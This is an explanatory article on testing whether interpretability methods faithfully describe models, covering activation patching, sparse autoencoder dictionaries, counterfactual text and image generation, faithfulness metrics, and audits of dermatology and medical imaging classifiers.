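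In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that networks spread information over many neurons, some of it in directions that later layers ignore, and that a good method should be able to find such patterns. They also show that the check can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, patching along $h_3$ gives an output of 5, but patching along only its connected part gives 1.8.

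That figure depends on how the check is done. Wu and colleagues use the connected part at its reduced length, which would give 2.6 for the misleading direction. The connected part gives 5 in both cases if it is rescaled to length 1, as in the original study's code. Neither version can therefore separate the two directions in this tiny network, but in GPT-2 the check produced a clear difference.

Wu and colleagues also object that flipping 4.2% of the answers amounts to finding nothing, since their own searches in other models have reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes half of the logit difference matters even if the answer stays the same. This supports measuring the logit difference, but the evidence would be stronger if the misleading direction had flipped more answers.

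Both sides accept that the patch changed the output. Their disagreement matters when an auditor wants to claim that a decision depended on a particular direction. The auditor can also test this by patching the whole component, which takes little extra work. If that has no effect, the auditor should suspect a dormant pathway or two signals that normally cancel.

### When a feature dictionary no longer fits

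A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from one collection of texts, but the auditor may use it on another, such as a bank's loan files. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change in the kind of text rotates the directions in which the activations vary most. The dictionary keeps its old directions, so its features describe the model's computation less accurately on the new texts.

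Their remedy rotates the dictionary to match about 2,000 activations from the new texts, then refits its directions. Each feature still activates on the same inputs with the same strength. The researchers measured faithfulness by removing the 32 most important features and recording the normalised drop in the output logit. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, the score for GPT-2 rose from 0.74 to 0.96. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, with a different kind of dictionary, it rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

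In one example, GPT-2 was about to predict "American". According to the old dictionary, three selected features had a combined effect of −0.55 on nationality words, meaning that they worked against them. With the adapted dictionary, the effect of the same features was +1.39, so an auditor using the old one would have got its direction wrong.

Rotation alone aligned the dictionary perfectly with the new activations but lowered GPT-2's score from 0.74 to 0.44, so alignment is not enough to make an explanation faithful. Before relying on any dictionary, an auditor can replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions on the audited texts and check that the model's decisions stay the same.

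### Turning an edited activation back into text

A change in a hidden state is hard to show to someone affected by a decision. Suppose a language model wrote a rejection letter, and an auditor wants to know what the letter would have said with the gender direction neutralised. Generating a new letter isn't enough, because random sampling would also change the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) solves this by keeping the randomness fixed.

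Their method relies on a known way to sample from a softmax. Add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's logit, and choose the token with the highest total. The rest follows Pearl's three steps:

1. For each token in the original text, draw random numbers that are consistent with the model having chosen that token.
2. Edit the hidden state or the weights.
3. Generate the text again, adding the same random numbers to the new logits.

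Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a logit of 5.0 and "Rome" 3.0 as the location of the Louvre, and the random numbers added to these logits are 0.3 and 0.9. "Paris" wins by 5.3 to 3.9. An edit changes the logits to 3.5 and 4.5, so "Rome" now wins by 5.4 to 3.8. With random numbers of 1.8 and 0.2, "Paris" would have won both times. An edit can therefore make "Rome" the more likely answer and still leave some texts unchanged.

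Ravfogel and colleagues tested an edit of this kind with MEMIT, a method that changes a stored fact by adjusting some of the model's weights. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 texts that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions placed it in Rome. Other details also changed, and in one text the museum's founding date went from 1308 to 1108 and its founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

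The researchers tested for side effects on unrelated subjects by having the models continue the openings of 500 random Wikipedia sentences for up to 25 tokens. An ideal edit would have left nearly all of these texts unchanged. MEMIT was the most precise method, but the normalised edit distance from the original texts was still 10% to 15%. Steering LLaMA3-8b towards honesty, or along a gender direction, changed the texts more. A steering vector that changes a hiring decision may therefore also have changed how the model processed the applicant's experience.

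The amount of changed text can exaggerate a side effect, because one different token alters the context for every token after it. Looking at the first difference helps separate the edit's direct effect from the changes that followed. The counterfactual text also depends on the assumption of Gumbel noise. Other sampling procedures can produce the same probabilities but a different counterfactual. Ravfogel and colleagues chose Gumbel noise because it is simple and has long been used in research on human choice.

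## Checking that the explanation describes the model and not the tool

Every explanation depends partly on the tool that produced it. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square adds edges, a generator adds details that usually occur together, and a large steering step can disrupt a language model. Before reporting a finding, an auditor therefore needs to test whether the tool caused it.

The simplest test is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and run the explanation again. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this with image classifiers. Some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same heat maps, so those maps showed edges in the photograph and not what the network had learned. The test also works for counterfactuals. If a search adds glasses and wrinkles to a face even when the age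 classifier has random weights, those changes come from the generator. Passing the test proves little, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong.

### Removing and restoring the top-ranked parts

A deletion curve shows how the model's score changes as the auditor removes parts of the input, starting with the highest-ranked. If the ranking is right, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small. For an insertion curve, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first. The score should then rise early, giving a large area.

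In this example, the classifier scores 0.9 if at least one of two dogs is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and dog A, dog B and the grass are patches of equal size.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Area (low is good) | Scores during insertion | Area (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, grass | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| A, grass, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
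| Grass, A, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 |

The second ranking gets the highest possible score on the insertion curve, although it puts grass above a dog. Its deletion curve is the same as that of the third ranking, which puts grass first. An auditor can tell all three rankings apart by computing both curves.

A ranking fails if its curves are no better than those of random rankings, so the auditor should plot curves for several random rankings alongside its own. If random deletion already sharply lowers the score, as it did with the black patches that Jain and colleagues used on ResNet-50, the auditor should try another fill before judging the explanation.

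### Comparing predicted and observed changes

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the attributions. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also tests their size:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I$ is the amount subtracted from each input, $\phi^\top I$ is the fall in score that the attributions predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. The auditor averages the squared error over many perturbations, and a lower average means the attributions predict the fall more accurately.

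Infidelity depends on which perturbations the auditor draws. If the auditor hides one dog at a time, the model's score never falls. Occlusion attributes 0 to each dog, which predicts this exactly, while the Shapley values of 0.4 each have an infidelity of 0.16. If the auditor always hides both dogs, the score falls by 0.8, so the infidelity is 0 for the Shapley values and 0.64 for occlusion. If the auditor hides A, B or both equally often, the infidelity is 0.11 for the Shapley values and 0.21 for occlusion. The best possible pair of attributions in this case, 0.27 each, still has an infidelity of 0.07, because no sum of separate contributions can represent "A or B".

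A useful baseline assigns zero attribution to every input. An explanation whose infidelity is no lower than this baseline's does not help predict how the model responds.

### Removing pixels and training again

All these scores run the model on altered images that it may never have learned to handle. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids this by training a new network on the altered images. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019):

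1. Rank the pixels in every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as half, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Compare its test accuracy with that of a network trained on images with random pixels removed.

If a method found the important pixels, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels does. For many popular methods, it did not. The only methods that beat the random ranking were VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, two of the methods that combine many noisy gradient maps.

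This result is evidence against the methods, but ROAR can also give a correct explanation a low score, because the new network can replace a removed feature with a correlated one. If a method removes every pixel of a bird, the new network can also learn to identify the bird from the shape of the hole. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the images, so it can rank methods across a dataset but can't confirm a single explanation of the original network.

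### Why the scores conflict, and how to choose

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that the best explanation of a decision can be different under each of three common criteria: infidelity, sufficiency (the fall in the model's score when only the top-ranked features remain) and comprehensiveness (the fall when those features are removed). In their example, a model with four features gives a score of 20, and removing each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

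| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Fall with only the top two (low is good) | Fall without the top two (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attributions in the first row exactly predict the effect of removing any single feature, yet the model scores only 1 when given just their top two features. More samples would not resolve this disagreement, because the three criteria measure different quantities. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they happen with real networks.

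Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a list of attributions doesn't specify which statement about the model has to be accurate. An auditor who tells a doctor that the diagnosis depends on a region should test that claim by deletion. Insertion suits the claim that the region is enough for the diagnosis, and infidelity suits numbers that readers will use to predict changes in the score. The auditor should choose the test before seeing the results, since otherwise they can pick whichever one makes the explanation look best.

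The purpose of an explanation can also narrow the choice. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to select the main reasons that US lenders must give rejected applicants. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the logit for default by 4, but neither raises it alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the logit by 4. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

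Scoring each factor by the effect of replacing it alone would solve this case, but it fails when either of two flaws is enough to trigger a penalty. Both flaws then score zero, as the two dogs did under occlusion. Shanklin and colleagues are firmer about the comparison profile, which they argue should be an applicant who only just qualifies, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the loan. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile for every input.

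### Five measures for counterfactuals

Running the target model once confirms that a counterfactual changes the decision. It is harder to test whether the decision changed for a reason worth reporting. In the June 2025 study that introduced SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer), Bender and colleagues proposed measures based on requirements that William Swartout and Johanna Moore set out for expert systems in 1993.

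| Measure | Calculation | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Flipped decisions divided by attempts | Only the easy images get an explanation |
| Transfer | Share of flips that also flip a separately trained copy | The flips depend on one particular set of weights |
| Sparsity | 1 minus the mean change in the other attributes divided by the largest change | Hair, age and background all change together |
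| Diversity | 1 minus the cosine similarity of the attribute changes in two counterfactuals | The second counterfactual repeats the first |
| Gain | Share of the classifier's errors that disappear after a repair using the counterfactuals | The repaired classifier still uses the shortcut |

For the transfer test, the researchers train a new network from different random weights to imitate the target model. If a counterfactual changes "smiling" by 2.0, "young" by 0.4 and "blond" by 0.2, the mean of the two smaller changes is 0.3, so the sparsity is $1 - 0.3/2.0 = 0.85$.

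Measuring gain requires a classifier with a known shortcut. A simulated teacher, which is given the feature that should decide the label, selects the counterfactuals that changed only the shortcut. The researchers retrain the classifier with these images under their original labels, then measure its accuracy on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If accuracy rises from 60% to 88%, retraining has removed 28 of the 40 percentage points of error, so the gain is 70%.

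### How SCE searches

Bender and colleagues designed SCE for a problem that a generator alone doesn't solve. Even among realistic images, a classifier's output has small bumps and flat stretches. A search that follows its gradient can stop at a bump that happens to cross the decision boundary, or find no slope to follow. SCE works as follows:

1. Train a smooth copy of the target model on blended images, adversarial examples and softened labels.
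2. Add noise to the photograph, clean it with a diffusion model, and use the smooth copy's gradient to take a step towards the other class.
3. Restore the original pixels in parts of the image, so that the change stays confined to a few regions.
4. Run the real target model, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until its decision changes.
5. Start again from the photograph, this time blocking the changes that the earlier counterfactual made.

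This usually gives one or two counterfactuals per photograph. A final step groups similar changes across the whole dataset and shows the group with the largest changes first.

### A tag planted on smiling faces

The researchers created a known shortcut by adding a mark resembling a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of celebrity photographs, so that the mark correlated with smiling. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier to recognise smiles in these photographs and compared SCE with three other diffusion methods. All figures in the table are percentages. The fourth column is the flip rate multiplied by the transfer rate.

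| Method | Flip rate | Transfer | Attempts that flip and transfer | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 19 | 29.3 | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 11 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 9 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 94 | 72.5 | 30.9 | 69.6 |

DiME's flip rate is more than twice ACE's, but so few of its flips transfer that ACE produces more usable counterfactuals from the same number of attempts. ACE's gain is also 12 times DiME's.

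DiME's transfer rate varies widely between classifiers. On photographs without the tag, 91% of its flips transferred, so a method that passes the test on one classifier still needs to be tested on others. SCE's advantage also varies. When a vision transformer replaced ResNet-18 on the tagged photographs, SCE's transfer rate fell to 63.9% and its gain fell to 30.9%, compared with 16.0% for ACE. On tissue images with a shortcut based on the hospital, SCE gained 22.0% and FastDiME gained 16.3%.

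The transfer test may favour SCE, because both rely on an imitation of the target model. Gain is less exposed to this problem. A flip that doesn't transfer still shows how the target model behaves, as any adversarial example does, but it reveals little about the features the model learned from its data.

Bender and colleagues also switched off SCE's parts one at a time, using synthetic images of a small square on a plain background. The correct label depends on the square's brightness. In the training images, the background's brightness usually agreed with the square's, and the classifier learned to use the background.

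| Version | Flip rate | Transfer | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| Without the sparsity step | 100.0 | 93.6 | 61.7 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
| Without smoothing | 2.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| Without blocking earlier changes | 98.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 | 7.4 | 89.9 |

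Smoothing matters most here. Without it, SCE flips only 2% of the decisions. That version's perfect sparsity score is almost meaningless because the average covers only the few successful flips. Blocking earlier changes raises diversity from 7.4% to 95.5% but adds only 3.5 points of gain, so one kind of counterfactual was nearly enough for this repair. The experiment covers only the squares, so it doesn't show how much each part contributes on faces or tissue.

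### The rerun of October 2026

A team with some of the same members reused the squares and the tissue images in the study that introduced DiDAE, which edits images along a dictionary of directions. The gains, in percent, changed greatly in one case and hardly at all in the other. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over four runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Squares, 2025 | Squares, 2026 | Tissue, 2025 | Tissue, 2026 |
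|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 | 38.8 ± 38.8 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 69.1 ± 3.5 | −3.8 | −3.9 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 66.3 ± 7.4 | 16.3 | 15.3 ± 3.1 |
| SCE | 93.4 | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 22.0 | 22.2 |

Random variation between runs could explain the change for ACE. ACE's standard deviation equals its mean, as it would if two runs gained 78% and two gained nothing, and the old 0.0 could have come from a run that gained nothing. Random variation can't plausibly explain the change for DiME, because the old 9.3 is 17 standard deviations below the new mean.

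The formula for gain also changed. In 2026, Bender and colleagues computed it from average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each combination of label and shortcut. This equals ordinary accuracy when the groups in the test set are the same size, as they were in 2026. The new formula therefore explains the jump only if the groups in the 2025 test set were very unequal in size.

The repair procedure is a more likely cause. In 2026, every method had two attempts per image, 800 counterfactuals for training and 200 for validation, and one round of retraining. The 2025 paper doesn't state these numbers. DiME's counterfactuals seem no better than before. In 2025, 31.9% of its attempts flipped the decision and 28.4% of those flips transferred, so 9.1% of all attempts did both. In 2026, the corresponding figure was 8.0% of images, counting the better of two attempts. Bender and colleagues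 say a few reasonable counterfactuals may be enough to repair a classifier on simple data. If so, the squares mostly test whether a method produces any useful counterfactuals.

The 2025 margins are therefore less reliable than the ranking. SCE still comes first on the squares in the rerun, but its lead over DiME shrinks from 84 points to 21.5. The rerun didn't include the tagged smiles, so DiME's gain of 3.0% there has been measured only once. In both studies the researchers were also testing their own new method, so a rerun by an unrelated group would be especially valuable.

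Gain also depends on the teacher. In a test on blond hair, DiDAE's gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9% when the teacher judged whole directions instead of individual images. Even so, Bender and colleagues now give gain more weight than the other measures, because a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass the transfer test. Something close to this happened on blond hair, where SCE's flips transferred 96.5% of the time although many painted masks or textures onto the faces.

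People can see such failures if they look at a fair sample. The researchers published every attempt by every method on 16 randomly drawn faces. An auditor can do the same. They can also plant a tag in their own images, train a similar classifier on them, and check whether the chosen method finds the tag.

### Did the classifier or the generator cause the change?

A counterfactual can transfer and still contain changes that don't affect the classifier's output. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that generator-based methods explain one black box with another. A new feature in the image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the kind of image the generator typically produces, or an artefact of the search. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier removed the target model from DVCE and got very similar images,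 a clear case of changes that owed little to the classifier.

One way to test whether an explanation describes the classifier or the generator is to run the same search on two classifiers known to rely on different features. If the counterfactuals look the same, they mostly reflect the generator. Another way is to make the suspected change without a generator, by pasting a tag into a real photograph or shifting its colours, and see whether the decision changes.

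Kelly and colleagues give up the generator altogether. They start with training images that the classifier labels as diseased. For each one, a tool called ReX hides many combinations of regions to find a small set of pixels that is enough for this label. In the version that worked best, hiding those pixels also has to change the label. Given a new image with the label "healthy", the method then proceeds as follows:

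1. Find the diseased image whose pixels are closest to those of the new image, and list the brightness values in its explanation.
2. Place a small rectangle on the new image, at the centre of where that explanation lay.
3. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
4. Continue until the label changes, using a larger rectangle if necessary.
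5. Smooth the outline of the changed area.

The procedure uses no random sampling and trains no new model. A doctor can also test one part of the anatomy by choosing where to put the rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues tested the new method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative. They counted a flipped decision as a success only if the changed image stayed within a set distance of the original. Measured by LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people, the method succeeded for 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 and for 67% of the skin lesions within 0.48. A GAN and a diffusion model also flipped many decisions but changed the images much more. For skin lesions, these two succeeded more often than the new method once the limit allowed larger changes.

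The comparison also revealed a sign of generator bias that is easy to check. The researchers measured the distance between every pair of images before and after the change. The GAN's counterfactuals were much more alike than the originals, so it was turning images of different patients into nearly the same diseased image.

### What the missing generator costs

Without a generator, nothing keeps the edited image realistic. The rectangle may contain tumour-like brightness values but look nothing like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accepted this and did not measure realism. They think an audit should reveal whether a meaningless patch is enough to produce the label "tumour".

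That argument holds for an engineer who wants to know what can go wrong. It is weaker for someone asking which features decide real cases, because the classifier may be reacting to an unfamiliar patch, as ResNet-50 did when it labelled half-masked photographs "crossword puzzle". ReX also hides regions by giving them a fixed value, so its explanations depend on that value. The study did not include a control with random values in the same rectangle, which would show whether the copied brightness values matter or whether any disturbance there flips the label. The algorithm smooths the patch after its last run of the classifier, so an auditor should run the classifier on the finished image.

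*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a generator but ties it to the classifier's own features. The method reflects an image's features across the decision boundary, moving them straight to the same distance on the other side, which swaps the two class probabilities. For example, a logit of 2.0 for the original class would pass through 0 and end at −2.0. A trained network turns each point along the way into an image.

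Using the classifier's features did not prevent adversarial examples. When Chowdhury and colleagues penalised the pixel distance between the original and the counterfactual, the network learned to add invisible noise that changed the label. They replaced this penalty with one that keeps a generated image's relative distances to the original and to real target images about the same whether measured in pixels or in features. They also trained the network to make realistic images, so some of their content can still come from the training data.

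### Counterfactuals that never use the classifier

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, August 2026) takes the opposite approach and leaves out the classifier. The method learns from two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. An encoder turns each scan into a StyleGAN2 code, and a separator splits the code into a common part and a part specific to tumours. To add a tumour, the method combines the common part of a healthy scan with the tumour part of another patient's scan.

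Two helper networks keep the parts separate during training. One is trained to predict from the common part which set a scan came from, and the other to predict the tumour part from the same input. The separator is trained to make both fail. Without these networks, a classifier gave the edited scans the intended label 53.5% of the time. The first network raised this to 63.8%, and both together raised it to 93.9%. The common part still contained some information about the set, which could be predicted from it correctly 58% of the time.

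The finished method flipped 95.3% of the decisions when adding tumours, compared with 97.7% for ACE and 94.7% for DiME, two methods that follow a classifier's gradients. When removing tumours, it flipped 91.4%, more than either of them. It took a quarter of a second per image, while ACE took 21 seconds and DiME almost five minutes. Its images were also the most realistic, as measured by FID.

He and Gori present independence from the classifier as an advantage, because a classifier's biases can't distort the images. But those biases are often what an auditor needs to find. The images show how the two datasets differ, so for the same scan the method would produce the same counterfactual whether a classifier relied on the tumour or on a hospital's image style. If most of the tumour scans came from one hospital, the method might also transfer that hospital's style, even if neither classifier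 used it.

The result also shows that a high flip rate proves little about the classifier, since a method that never consulted it flipped about as many decisions as methods built around it. The classifier-free method is therefore a useful control. If a search guided by the classifier makes the same changes, those changes may only reflect the data. A change that appears only in the guided search is a better candidate for a shortcut used by the classifier. The 4.7% of scans that received a tumour but kept the label "healthy" are also worth examining, because they may contain tumours that the classifier misses.

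## Auditing a model from start to finish: two medical imaging studies

A counterfactual that passes these checks still describes only one image, while a claim such as "this classifier relies on skin colour" is about thousands. An auditor who looks through enough counterfactuals can find an example to support almost any such claim. Two studies of medical classifiers show how to get from examples to a general finding. In one, two dermatologists examined hundreds of image pairs without knowing which classifier each pair came from. In the other, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists discussed edited images.

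### Ten generators for five skin classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers: two phone apps, two academic models and an imitation of a competition winner. They extracted the apps' weights from the installation files and checked on 1,000 images that their copies gave the same or nearly the same outputs as the apps. They used only the melanomas and similar-looking harmless lesions from two datasets, which came to 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. Doctors take dermoscopic images through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

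The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier and each set of images, using a revised version of Progressive Exaggeration. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor. It turns an original image into two counterfactuals, one that the classifier rates benign and one that it rates malignant. Comparing the two counterfactuals is safer than comparing either with the original. If the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, the blur appears in both, so nobody will mistake it for a reason behind the classifier's decision.

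The main change is to the discriminator, the network that trains the generator to produce realistic images. In the original method, it compares a generated image with real images that get the same prediction. If the lesions that a classifier rates malignant often have a ruler beside them, adding a ruler makes a "malignant" counterfactual more likely to pass as real, even if the classifier ignores rulers. DeGrave and colleagues' discriminator compares generated images with real images regardless of their prediction, so adding a ruler no longer helps.

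They infer that every attribute that differs within a pair affects the classifier. This inference is too strong because the attributes may still be entangled. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues used a different kind of generator to remove an enlarged heart from chest X-rays, and it also removed the pacemaker. An auditor who saw only the edited images might conclude that a heart classifier relied on pacemakers.

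DeGrave and colleagues also reduced the training weight that keeps counterfactuals close to the original, from 100 to 3, so that people could see the differences. The pairs therefore show which way a classifier leans, but not the smallest change that would reverse its decision.

### Turning image pairs into counts

The researchers first discarded pairs in which both images fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold. Two dermatologists then rejected images with visible artefacts. An original stayed in the study only if its pairs passed both tests for all five classifiers. That left 92 photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. The researchers took 100 images from ISIC to match, giving 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

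This screening makes the comparison between classifiers fair, because all five are tested on the same lesions. But it left only about a tenth of the Fitzpatrick17k photographs, and the classifiers may use other attributes on lesions that the generators could not edit convincingly.

The dermatologists worked separately. The software shuffled the pairs from different classifiers together and put the malignant counterfactual on the left or right at random. For each pair, the dermatologists chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then recorded what differed and which image showed more of it. Twenty pairs took about 30 minutes, so one person would need about 24 hours to go through all 960.

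For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The researchers then merged descriptions such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" into a list of standard attributes. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists chose from this list but could still type in new ones. A list written in advance would have been quicker, but it might not have included skin grooves.

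An attribute's score in a given direction is the share of judgements, across all images and dermatologists, that mention it in that direction. Suppose two dermatologists each judge 100 pairs. They note more brown spots in the malignant image in 60 of the 200 judgements, and more in the benign image in 25. The scores are 30% and 12.5%. DeGrave and colleagues call a direction predominant if its count is more than twice the other's, so brown spots would count as a malignant sign. If the benign count were 35, neither direction would be predominant.

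### What the classifiers relied on

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier on both sets of images, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It usually shifted the prediction towards melanoma, as it would a dermatologist's. The other attributes varied much more between classifiers.

| Classifier | Training images | Distinctive findings |
|---|---|---|
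| DeepDerm (academic) | Dermoscopic and ordinary | A pinker image lowers the malignancy score |
| ModelDerm 2018 (academic) | Ordinary | Departs from the usual reading of dark pigment on dermoscopic images |
| Scanoma (phone app) | Unpublished | A pinker image raises the score, and prominent skin grooves lower it |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (phone app) | Unpublished | Responds to atypical pigment networks, as dermatologists do |
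| SIIM-ISIC (competition model) | Dermoscopic, light skin only | Responds most to a blue-white veil and to darker surrounding skin |

Brown spots on the surrounding skin raised some classifiers' scores and lowered others'. In pairs of dermoscopic images, hair usually appeared in the benign image, but in pairs of ordinary images it sometimes appeared in the malignant one. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that a classifier had wrongly linked hairiness with the likelihood of melanoma, and that an audit gives developers a chance to correct such errors.

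Some of these attributes could carry real information. Brown spots may reflect years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, and skin grooves may reveal which part of the body the photograph shows. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature showing that doctors commonly use them as signs. They consider the model's use of lighting and colour balance almost certainly undesirable.

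Scanoma's ratings agreed best with the dermatologists' overall impressions, although other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier's agreement with doctors on counterfactuals is therefore a poor substitute for testing its accuracy on real patients.

### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

A count of attributes depends on the generators, so DeGrave and colleagues tested one finding without using generators. Existing software can change the colour of a photograph, though it cannot add an atypical pigment network without changing anything else. They converted all 20,260 ISIC images to a colour space that separates lightness from tint, shifted the tint by a fixed amount in various directions, and ran the classifiers again.

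The results agreed in direction with the dermatologists' counts. Pinker images got lower malignancy scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma. According to the preprint, the largest change in any classifier's output was a drop of 0.17, for DeepDerm. With a cut-off of 0.5, a drop of that size would change the label of a lesion that scored 0.6 but not of one that scored 0.8.

The tint shift experiment is the strongest evidence in the study, because it uses real images and a change that the researchers fully control. It also shows that the number of times dermatologists noted an attribute does not measure a classifier's sensitivity to it. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the tint shift changed DeepDerm's output most. The count for an attribute also depends on how many images it could apply to, how readily the generator changes it, and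 how easily people notice it.

The tint shift leaves lightness unchanged, so it cannot resolve the study's most worrying finding. In the ordinary photographs, the second most common difference was that the skin around the lesion was consistently darker in the malignant image. The darkening sometimes covered all the skin and sometimes only the edge of the lesion or an area in shadow. The cause could be skin tone, lighting or camera exposure, which the generators do not separate.

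DeGrave and colleagues point out that either explanation could harm people with dark skin. Many cameras are designed to reproduce light skin well, so a classifier that responds only to exposure could still give different results for patients with different skin tones. Photographing the same lesions at several exposures would separate the effect of exposure from that of skin tone.

### Eight tasks and an expert panel

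In *Explaining counterfactual images*, a commentary on the dermatology audit, Lang, Traynis and Liu (2023) wrote that doctors' expertise makes such classifiers easier to audit. Their team had taken a similar approach to eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays, training classifiers for eight tasks and using StylEx to change one attribute at a time.

They ranked attributes by the share of images in which changing the attribute moved the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15. They used the same threshold for every task, although predictions near 0.5 are easier to move by that amount than predictions near 0 or 1. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.65 takes an increase of 0.6 in the logit, while raising it from 0.02 to 0.17 takes 2.3. Only 4.5% of the training images for the cataract task showed a cataract. If a classifier gives most healthy eyes a probability near 0.02, an attribute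 needs a much larger effect on the logit to count.

The panel included an ophthalmologist for the eye images and a radiologist for the X-rays. The doctors described what changed in the edited images, and the whole panel discussed why those features might help the classifier. The table shows some of the results. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

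| Image | Prediction | AUC | What raised the prediction | The panel's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Fainter blood vessels; thicker eyeliner | Known sign; likely confounder |
| Front of the eye | High long-term blood sugar | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin | Possible new sign |
| Retina | Smoker | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known association |
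| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower small arteries | Known association |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier research |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | 0.97 | Enlarged left side of the heart; exposure | Known sign; likely confounder |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | Lower collarbones | Likely confounder |

Finding the cataract spokes and the enlarged heart is a useful check, because a method that missed such well-known signs would not deserve much trust on unfamiliar ones. In some cases, however, the experts could see that the image changed but could not clearly describe the change or explain it.

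The result on X-ray exposure needs another experiment before anyone relies on it. The paper's results section links a higher probability of "abnormal" to overexposed, darker images, while its abstract and discussion link it to underexposed ones. The panel's explanation is that hospitals often X-ray very sick patients in bed with portable machines, which produce images of more variable quality. That explanation fits either direction. Brightening and darkening real X-rays and running the classifier again would show which one is correct.

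The team did check the data for the collarbones, which sit higher in portable X-rays than in standard ones. Black patients in the United States are in hospital more often, so the panel expected them to have more portable X-rays, and expected high collarbones to raise the prediction of Black race. Instead, high collarbones lowered it. Lang and colleagues found that Black patients made up a smaller share of the portable X-rays than of the standard ones in their dataset, which fits the classifier's behaviour.

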